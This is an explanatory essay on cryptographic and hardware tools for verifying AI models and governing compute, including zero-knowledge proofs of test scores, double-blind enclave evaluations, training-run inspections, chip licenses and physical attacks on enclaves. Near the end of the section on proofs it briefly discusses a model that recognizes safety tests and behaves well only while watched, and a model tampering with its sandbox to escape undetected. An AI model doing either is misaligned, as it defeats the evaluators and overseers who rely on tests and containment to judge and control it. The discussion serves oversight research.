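Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed new developments in cryptography twice. Garfinkel (2017) concentrated on FHE and on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) expanded the discussion of FHE to cover computing on confidential data in general. Its example was MPC, a tool for people who have secrets to keep from one another. Garfinkel's historical examples, codes in a world war and private business on the internet, also involve people protecting themselves from other people.

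Miles Brundage and many co-authors brought this way of thinking to AI companies. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), they asked how developers could make *verifiable claims*, meaning claims that others can assess, about whether their systems are safe, secure, fair or private. They wanted developers to earn trust by routinely giving enough evidence for their claims. They also warned that such claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that laws and enforcement matter greatly.

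Later that year Trask, Garfinkel and several others published *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Co-author Eric Drexler proposed the term *structured transparency*, which means using technical tools to control precisely who learns what. The paper came out of two years of conversations between AI safety and privacy researchers.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the aim with a classic puzzle. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a bank balance. With MPC or a secure enclave, they can learn only who is richer. Similarly, an outside evaluator could learn a model's score without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

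### How a developer can prove a test score

The first half of that is possible with mathematics alone. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer can prove a test score while keeping the weights private. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the developer publishes once and anyone can check. The procedure has five steps:

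1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, a short string that acts as their fingerprint.
2. The developer names a public test, including the questions, the correct answers and the rule for grading.
3. The developer runs the model on every question and records the intermediate results.
4. From this record, the developer computes a proof that some set of weights has the published hash and gets the stated score on the test.
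5. Anyone can check the proof against the hash, the test and the score.

The hash *commits* the developer to the weights because nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. Many proof systems hash the data in a tree, by cutting it into blocks, hashing each block, and then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. To reveal one block out of a billion, the developer shows the block and about 30 hashes, and anyone can confirm that they lead to the published hash.

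The fourth step is the difficult one, because checking the proof has to take much less work than running the model. Most of a neural network's computation is adding up products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes *sumcheck*, a method that many recent systems use to prove that such sums are correct.

Suppose a network multiplies the inputs 1 and 2 by the weights 2 and 3, and the developer claims that the total is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The weights lie on the line 2 + *x*, which is 2 at *x* = 0 and 3 at *x* = 1. The inputs lie on the line 1 + *x*. The developer multiplies the two lines and sends the result:

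(2 + *x*)(1 + *x*) = 2 + 3*x* + *x*².

The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 6, add up to 8. The checker then picks a random *x*, say 5, where the formula gives 42. The developer has to show that the committed weights and inputs give 7 and 6 at that point. Since 7 × 6 is 42, the checker accepts.

A developer who claimed a total of 9 would need a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, such as 2 + 4*x* + *x*². At *x* = 5 this gives 47, but the committed numbers give 42. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of *x*, so a false one almost never passes a check at a random *x* from a large enough range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that chooses *x* from about 2^124 values. Longer sums take more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 products needs only ten rounds.

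The developer can generate each random number without the checker by hashing everything in the proof so far, which prevents the developer from choosing convenient numbers. Some parts of a network, such as the sigmoid curve that Trask replaced with a polynomial, are not sums of products. For these, the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a table of correct pairs. A zero-knowledge system also masks leftover values like the 7, which would otherwise reveal something about the weights.

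A valid proof shows that weights with a particular hash got a particular score on a particular test. But the test may be a bad one, and customers may be using a different model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions *fairwashing*, in which a company gives users a biased model and substitutes an unbiased one during an audit. A company might also quietly serve a smaller model to save money, which was the concern behind the early proof system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues). To rule out substitution, the company has to attach to every answer a proof that the answer came from the model with the published hash.

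### What it costs to prove an answer

Until recently, cryptographic proofs of a model's computation looked far too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, spent 986 seconds on the commitment and then 803 seconds proving one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. The paper also repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for the commitments.

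That estimate is far too high because it assumes the developer proves every token separately and makes a new commitment each time. The weights don't change, so the developer can reuse one commitment. A language model can also process a finished text in a single pass, which is why recent systems prove a whole reply at once, as Xia and colleagues note. zkLLM's 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens. A system that ran at the same speed and also checked the choice of each token would take about 13 minutes to prove the reply.

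Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 401 billion weights that uses 16 billion of them for each token. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving a test score, because it certifies how well a committed model does on texts that an auditor chooses. The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues, Solberg, Anchuri and colleagues, and *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different system that happens to share the Llama model's name:

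| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s (0.39 s per token) | 2.4 s (for a 7-billion-weight model) |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | one pass over about 32 tokens | 21.8 s (0.68 s per token) | not given |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | a whole reply | 0.69–0.94 s per token | 1–3.7 s |
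| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion weights | performance on a 512-token text | 131 s (0.26 s per token) | under 0.5 s |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | the model's answers | 0.019 s per token | not given |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | a whole reply, 4,096 tokens with the prompt | 92.5 s (0.023 s per token) | 19 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | one new token after 1,024 others | 58.8 s (0.057 s per token read) | about 21 s |

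The systems ran on different hardware, and zkLLMPoT's time includes only the operations it covers. Even so, Sable proves a token about 17 times as fast as zkLLM did, on a model more than twice the size.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove that a text was computed correctly as to compute it. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The best encrypted language models of late 2026 were still thousands of times slower than unencrypted ones. Proving a computation is easier than running it encrypted because the developer can see all the numbers. The model runs at full speed, and the proof can follow after the user gets the answer.

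At these prices, a developer can afford to prove the answers in a test, but hardly every answer a service gives. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving a test of 1,000 such requests would cost about $64 and take 26 hours on one GPU. A company that proved every answer it gave would need at least 40 times as much computing power as it already uses. In June 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still called systems like DeepProve "early-stage infrastructure" and advised against treating them as a replacement for ordinary serving.

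Random checks would cost much less. Suppose the company commits to all its answers at the end of each day, and an auditor then picks 100 at random and demands proofs. If the company used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, the auditor would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. But if the company gave one customer in a million a dangerous model, the auditor would almost certainly miss it.

### What the fastest systems leave out

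Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one that follows a sequence of 1,024. FlashProve's top speed of 111 tokens per second, reached when it handles 24 sequences together, counts every token it reads. The 24 sequences take about 220 seconds, so it certifies one new token roughly every nine seconds. An optional setting checks all the tokens in a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a complete one.

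Sable's proofs cover the random choices and the end of the reply, but they are not zero-knowledge, so they leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a company's secret weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, while FlashProve hides the weights.

Both systems also change the model. Ordinary AI hardware rounds numbers, and its results can depend on which other requests it is processing. A proof requires one exact answer, so Sable and FlashProve each replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On one collection of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original about the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These differences may not matter much in practice, since two other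 models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But the proof covers only the whole-number version, so it proves nothing about a company's product if the company tests that version and sells the original.

Software bugs are a risk here too. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

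Anchuri and colleagues offer a check that needs less computation but isn't exact. The provider commits to the value of every neuron. The client picks a random output neuron and confirms that its value follows from the neurons that feed into it. The client then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. This takes the provider milliseconds. It caught every tested substitute that behaved very differently from the promised model, but the researchers don't claim that it would catch a subtle change. It also reveals some of the model's internal values.

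*Maverick* instead puts the work on the client, which stores random combinations of the weights and uses them to check the server's multiplications. The server only has to run the model. For Llama 4, the client has to store 3.3 gigabytes, compared with about 400 for the full weights.

All of these methods check only the model, not the software around it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI agent also relies on tools such as web search, which often run on the provider's machines. A provider could run the right model but feed it invented search results, and a proof of the model's computation would still be valid.

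### Audits in which neither side sees the other's secrets

For anyone to be able to check a proof of a model's test results, the test must be public, and developers may train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Trask and Messing's group cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 language models it examined. Evaluators therefore prefer to keep their questions secret. But to test a company's private model, they normally have to send the questions to the company's servers, and their main protection is a promise not to record them.

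The company could send its model to the evaluator instead, but few companies would. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and that governments and developers increasingly treat protecting them as a national security issue.

A secure enclave can hold both sides' secrets at once. It slows the computation by less than 5%, far less than a zero-knowledge proof does, but everyone has to trust the maker of the chip.

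OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The procedure took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the test. Participants asked for something as simple as the lock icon that shows a website is secure.

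The first test with real secrets came in 2026, when outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's private models, with questions that Google could not see (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, August 2026). AVERI, an auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts tried to get the model to help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other things. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other evaluation, with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

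Before uploading anything, each side checks which software the enclave is running. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes, and each side compares them with the hashes of code it trusts. Both then upload their files over encrypted connections. The enclave runs a program only after both sides have approved it, sends the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

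A program is hard to approve when it contains the other side's trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. A separate tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays, and that none of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, without knowing what the code does.

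The pilots didn't fully achieve this. Gemini uses some of Google's own components, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source code.

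A more serious gap is Google's role. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to conspire to read what is inside. In these pilots, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The evaluators therefore had to rely on the company they were hiding the questions from. Google says flatly in its announcement that it cannot see the prompts, but the technical report acknowledges that the design increases the trust placed in Google. The pilots made it much harder for Google to read the questions, particularly by accident, but did not prove that it couldn't.

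The technical report gives no test scores, so it adds nothing to public knowledge about how safe Gemini is. Its main finding is that two organizations with real secrets agreed to use an enclave and that, as in 2024, lawyers and code reviews delayed them more than the computing did.

### A true statement about the wrong thing

Christiano wanted to encrypt Hal so that it couldn't affect anyone, whereas these newer uses of cryptography constrain the developer. A company that has published a hash of its model can't switch to another model and still prove that its answers came from the published one. Such checks are useful even if the AI is harmless, and organizations have been willing to pay for them. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year, $10.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for testing leading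 models in enclaves. NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations.

Trask and colleagues briefly return to containment, speculating that an enclave could help with testing highly capable models because the hash would no longer match if a model tampered with its sandbox, and the machine would stop. But in describing enclaves, they also warn that someone with access could change the code after the enclave has sent out its signed hash. A model that found a way to do the same might go undetected.

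The argument against relying on proofs is that proving a claim does not make it important. MLCommons, which supplied the prompts for one of the Gemini pilots, warns that a good result on its safety benchmark "does not mean that your model is safe", only that the test found no critical weakness. An early version of the benchmark used only prompts written by experts, omitted several important hazards, and gave results that differed considerably from the model's actual behavior. A zero-knowledge proof of the score would not have fixed any of these problems.

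A developer can also choose which true statement to prove. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, which found that one laboratory had tested 27 private versions of a model and published only the best. Suppose 27 versions would each get 80% of questions right in the long run, and each takes a different test of 100 questions. The best would score about 88% by luck alone. The laboratory could commit to that version and give a valid proof of its score. Preventing this would require the laboratory to publish a hash for every version before testing and report every result, and someone would have to check that it hadn't left any out.

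*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about evaluation, lists six kinds of information people need to interpret a result. They include who the auditors were, what they set out to test, what access they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Cryptography can show that the test ran as described, but most of the list concerns people's choices and interests.

The hardest case is a model that recognizes a safety test and behaves well until the test ends. Its answers are real, its score is correct, and the proof of that score is valid. To tell such a model from a safe one, researchers would probably have to study its internal activations, which a zero-knowledge proof hides by design. An enclave might be more useful, because evaluators could submit a program to examine the activations without receiving the weights. The 2026 pilots covered only the model's answers.

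## Cryptography in chips and compute governance

A company can prove that one model passed a test while secretly training another. But training the second model takes computing power, which is hard to hide. The largest training runs use thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and only a few factories can make those chips. *Compute governance* means enforcing rules on AI through the chips and data centers it needs.

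Christiano wanted to encrypt the AI itself. Compute governance builds the cryptography into the chips instead. A chip might sign a record of its work, or stop working unless somebody sends it a signed license. The AI runs unencrypted at close to full speed, which avoids most of the overhead that made encrypted boxes unattractive to Christiano and Dalrymple. These schemes control who can train or run a model, but because the model is unencrypted, they don't protect the computer from it.

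### Inspecting a training run afterwards

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, modeled his plan on nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to check what a country does with them. AI chips pose a similar problem because training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as training a useful one. Governments might agree to limit the total computation in a training run, ban some kinds of training data, or require approval for models that score above a certain level on a test. Shavit wanted them to be able to check each other's compliance without seeing each other's models:

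1. During training, each chip holds part of the network's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies those weights to the developer's storage, and records their hash where only the firmware can write.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and complete copies of the weights saved at intervals, called *checkpoints*. The inspectors receive only hashes of it.
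3. The inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of all chips and their owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, and read the recorded hashes.
4. For every hash, the developer has to supply the transcript of the run that produced it. The inspectors re-run parts of the training to see whether the data really leads from one checkpoint to the next.
5. If the transcript is genuine, a program checks whether the run followed the rules.

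The last two steps run on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors learn whether the run passed without seeing the data or the weights. The moments in the first step have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand.

The directory in the third step depends on tracking chips from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Shavit proposed that an international consortium count the chips as they leave these plants, follow each one to its first owner, and record every later sale. Without the directory, a developer could train on chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

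### How much the inspectors have to check

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 49,000 of them for a month on a forbidden run. A randomly chosen chip has a 49% chance of having been used in the run. If each chip records a hash every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used will have recorded at least one by the end of the month. Inspecting one random chip therefore has about a 47% chance of finding evidence, and inspecting four has a 92% chance. Shavit calculated that about 60 inspections a year would catch a run of this size 90% of the time.

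Smaller runs are much harder to find. To catch one the size of GPT-3's, which 121 H100s could complete in a month, inspectors would have to check the same developer's chips about 24,300 times a year. Shavit also estimated that catching any run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

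Inspectors also check the transcript by sampling, since re-running all of it would take as much computation as the original training. The checkpoints divide the transcript into segments, and the inspectors re-run some of these at random. Suppose that 1% of the segments are false and the inspectors re-run 300. Each has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

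Re-running 300 random segments works almost equally well whether the transcript has 10,000 segments or a million, but the inspectors' share of the computation falls from 3% to 0.03%. But more segments require more checkpoints, and Shavit noted that each checkpoint of a large model may take terabytes. At one terabyte each, 10,000 checkpoints would take up 10,000 terabytes. Like random checks of a company's answers, this method usually misses rare lies. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, re-running 300 has about a 3% chance of finding it.

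A developer might instead try to forge a transcript that passes every check. The crudest way is to claim that the final weights were the network's random starting weights, so no training took place. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short number with a public formula. Cleverer forgeries are harder to rule out. Even an honest re-run gives slightly different weights because hardware varies slightly, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. Nobody had a provably secure way to check transcripts, and Shavit left this as an open problem. He noted that inspectors have one advantage, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before learning how they will test it.

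### Proving which data a model learned from

A few months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed several such tests. The main one relies on the fact that a language model, just after training on a text, predicts it slightly better than similar texts it has never seen. This advantage fades as training continues.

To measure the effect, the inspectors set some texts aside and compare the model's *loss*, or prediction error, on the two kinds of text:

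memorization = (average loss on the texts set aside) − (loss on this text).

If the average loss is 3.0 and the loss on a particular text is 2.8, the memorization is 0.2. If the developer used a text in the tenth segment, as claimed, memorization of that text should jump at the tenth checkpoint. Inspectors need to test only about 1% of the texts in each segment. This test and some related checks together take 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

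Inspectors can also use the jumps to check whether the developer skipped some of the data. They choose a threshold so that 10% of the texts set aside have jumps below it. Skipped texts should behave like those texts, so about 10% of them should fall below the threshold too. If 5% of all the texts in a segment fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about half of the segment. In experiments with GPT-2, this method distinguished segments with no skipped data from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5%.

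Extra data is harder to detect because the inspectors don't know which texts to test. But unreported training moves the weights farther than usual, and re-running the segment gives a different result. Choi and colleagues could detect the change when they added 5% computer code to a single segment. A developer who added a modest amount to a few segments would probably escape detection.

They also made it harder to prepare a false dataset that produces the same model. The developer hashes the entire dataset and uses the hash to choose both the starting weights and the order of the texts. Changing one letter changes the whole order, so the recorded checkpoints no longer match the dataset.

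This defense requires the dataset to exist before training starts, so it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data as it acts. That is a large gap now that companies train agents by having them act in simulated environments. The tests also can't reliably detect a hidden backdoor, which may take very little data to create. They provide promising evidence about ordinary training on a fixed collection of text, but the experiments used language models with at most a billion weights.

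### Chips that need a license

Inspections catch violations after they happen, but a chip that works only with a valid license could prevent them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every advanced data-center chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current license from its manufacturer or a regulator.

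The license is a short message with the chip's serial number and an expiry date, signed with the issuer's secret key. The chip contains the matching public key, so it can check the signature but can't produce one. If a buyer smuggles the chip into a forbidden country, the issuer doesn't renew the license, and the chip stops working when it expires.

If a chip's license lasts a set number of days, the chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. A license could avoid this by allowing a set number of operations instead. At 10^15 operations a second, the speed Shavit assumed for an H100, a license for 7.8 × 10^21 operations lasts 90 days at full use. RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, examined licenses of this kind, which work without a network connection, in a working paper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes chip controls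 as a way to build a "pause button" for AI, recommends offline licenses as a step governments can take before more flexible controls are ready.

A single module is an obvious target for anyone who wants to disable the license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for authorization independently. An attacker would have to defeat many of them instead of one. The proposal requires a new chip design, so it can't help with chips that companies already own.

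Many of the necessary parts exist. CNAS says that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with some of the required features. These features stop iPhones from installing unauthorized apps and let Google check remotely that nobody has tampered with its servers. In 2021 Nvidia used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the required features secure enough for governance, mostly because commercial versions don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

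Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and concluded that engineers had hardly examined most of what the policy proposals relied on. Working components are not enough to show that a system is secure if nobody has tested the whole system against a determined attacker.

### Checking where a chip is

Export officials would often be satisfied to know that a chip is still in the country they approved for its sale. A *ping* can establish this. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key built into its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

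Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster. If a chip's reply reaches the server within five milliseconds, the signal covered at most 1,500 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, can't answer a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away.

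The ping locates the key rather than the chip. Someone who managed to copy the key out of a chip could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chip to Shanghai. A ping also doesn't show what a chip is computing, so it can help detect smuggling but not a forbidden training run in an approved data center.

### Several signatures for a large run

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines licensing, location checks and verification in a design called *flexHEG*. The original concept came from Dalrymple, a co-author, whose plan for a boxed superintelligence also relied on guarded hardware that erases itself. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, through which all data and instructions must pass. Opening the enclosure would wipe the keys and could also destroy the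 chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Because the guarantee processor can monitor everything going into and out of the chip, it can sign statements about the chip's work. Thousands of these processors could add up their records and certify that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing its exact size. They could also enforce rules, such as halting any run above a certain size unless several governments had signed an approval. The owner of a chip could set its rules, or a group of states could set them for everyone. A chip would stop working if it missed a regular firmware update, perhaps due every three months.

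The whole design would have to be open so that rival countries could check it for hidden weaknesses, and those countries would also have to monitor its manufacture. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered building the controls into new chips, adding them to existing chips, and relying on firmware or software changes. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

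Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a much blunter control in his essay *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that requires three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any signature was missing, the hardware would stop. He wanted to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time, so that people could prepare for more advanced AI. He would support this only if convinced that holding people legally liable for the harm their AI does was not enough.

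In Buterin's scheme, the same signatures would work for every device. Nobody could use them to switch off one company's or country's devices while sparing another's, so the three bodies would have less reason to abuse their power. But they also couldn't switch off a single smuggler's devices. Each of CNAS's licenses is tied to a particular chip, so whoever issues them can cut off a smuggler but can also favor some companies or countries over others.

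Requiring all three signatures also makes an accidental shutdown likely. If each body has an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance that at least one signature is missed during the year is 1 − 0.99^156, or 79%. The holders of a boxed AI's threshold key face the same trade-off between misuse and deadlock, but if they disagree, the AI's answers just stay encrypted, whereas a missing signature here would stop most of the world's data centers. A grace period would make accidents less likely, but would also delay a pause in an emergency.

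*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install special verification hardware in the data centers and build another data center that the countries jointly verify and use for private computations. This additional data center closely resembles Shavit's trusted cluster. The paper's outlook is less optimistic for verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons, partly because countries are unlikely to agree to detailed checks on them.

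### Keeping weights from thieves

Developers also want secure chips for a more immediate reason, to stop people from stealing their models. A model's weights fit on ordinary disks, and a thief who copies them can run the model anywhere. *Confidential computing* prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a secure enclave, so a thief who copies the disk or an administrator who inspects the server finds only encrypted data. The developer releases the decryption key only to an enclave that has proved which software it is running.

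In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated how the security module in an Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of a model, according to a *Wired* article excerpted in CNAS (2024). Petrie and colleagues propose going further, with chips that release weights only to other approved chips. A company could then place its model in another country's data center. The host country could use the model privately but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the company couldn't take it back.

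This is a kind of box, but it restricts copying instead of communication. The model can still send messages to its users and act through whatever tools they give it. Large models also need many chips at once. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support this, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Demand for security has done more to get these features built than demand for governance. Companies will pay to protect a model that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, and the hardware that protects it can also sign statements for an inspector. Shavit hoped this would help compute governance, since a regulator is more likely to require a feature that customers already want.

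### A $50 attack

In autumn 2025 researchers published three cheap ways of getting secrets out of enclaves, all requiring physical access to the machine. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, broke enclaves on Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to prove which code it is running, with equipment that cost about $1,000. TEE.fail, from the same two universities and the company Synkhronix, cost less than $1,000 and worked on machines with newer memory. TEE.fail recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that an attacker could also use them to fake the proofs behind Nvidia's confidential computing.

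Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what these products are meant to stop. That is reasonable for a company protecting its model weights from hackers, because hackers on the internet can't attach a device to a server and guards can keep other people out of the building. It is a problem for a government that wants to control a smuggled chip, because the smuggler has the chip and can spend months attacking it. Under a treaty, the country being inspected has physical access too, because it owns both the chips and the building.

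The attacks on signing keys are worse for governance than attacks that reveal a single secret, because a country that extracts the key from one chip may be able to sign false reports about that chip's location and work for as long as others trust the key. Shavit had assumed that a determined government could defeat any chip in its possession, so he wanted inspectors to examine chips in person for damage. FlexHEG's self-erasing enclosure is meant to make such attacks fail, but its designers still had to show that they could build one that would withstand attacks by a government's laboratories.

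Encrypted boxes faced the same objection about secrecy, but fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) addresses it better because an attacker with complete control of the computer still sees only ciphertexts.

### Chips in Congress

In the United States, the main proposal to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require a way to track advanced AI chips through inspections of data centers, statements from companies, or pings. Its purpose is to stop smuggling to China. It wouldn't require expiring licenses or limit what anyone may train.

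The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia had been more positive in private. He recalled its reaction to the technical requirements as "yeah, of course we can do this", though he said the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

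Both statements could be accurate. Writing software that answers pings is easy, and Nvidia already has monitoring software. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) mentions this software, called Fleet Intelligence. Making the answers trustworthy when a smuggler has the chip is much harder, and the attacks of 2025 support the association's doubts about this.

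Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. In July, Chow reported that it was part of a package with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill in early December.

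The two measures partly conflict. Shavit hoped that better verification would let governments relax their export bans and instead check how buyers used the chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) likewise presents hardware controls as a way to balance security with the competitiveness of American firms. If Congress bans the best chips outright, China's government gains little by accepting checks on them.

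### Who may switch a chip off

China's objections concern security as well as trade. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for chip tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them.

CNAS also rejects secret back doors, and its licenses would be public. But for a buyer, a license that a foreign government can decline to renew is a kill switch whether or not it is secret. A country that ran its hospitals and banks on such chips would give that government a way to threaten it, so the country would have a strong reason to buy or build chips without the lock, which the licensing system would not cover.

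Dividing the signing power among several countries helps with this, as threshold keys help with a boxed AI, but it doesn't settle which countries should sign. If the United States and China each have a veto, either can stop the other's data centers by refusing to renew. Without vetoes, each may fear that the other signers will outvote it. Petrie and colleagues consider promising owners some uses that nobody could ever revoke. This would make the chips easier to sell but give up some of the control the lock was meant to provide.

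Other critics object to the monitoring itself. Several readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared one plan to a "global panopticon" because the United States and China would both know where all AI chips are. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog, defends the plan as a way to keep either country from secretly breaking an agreement. The comparison seems exaggerated for data-center chips, which mostly belong to large organizations that already keep records of them. Shavit and Buterin both exempt personal computers from their proposals, and Shavit considers policing them at the hardware level ethically unacceptable.

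Shavit acknowledged that a thief could run stolen weights on consumer chips, which his plan exempts. By 2023 companies had also sold hundreds of thousands of data-center chips, many without the security features his plan needs. Chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish that work from AI training. He proposed letting owners exempt some chips at first and pressing them to exempt fewer over time.

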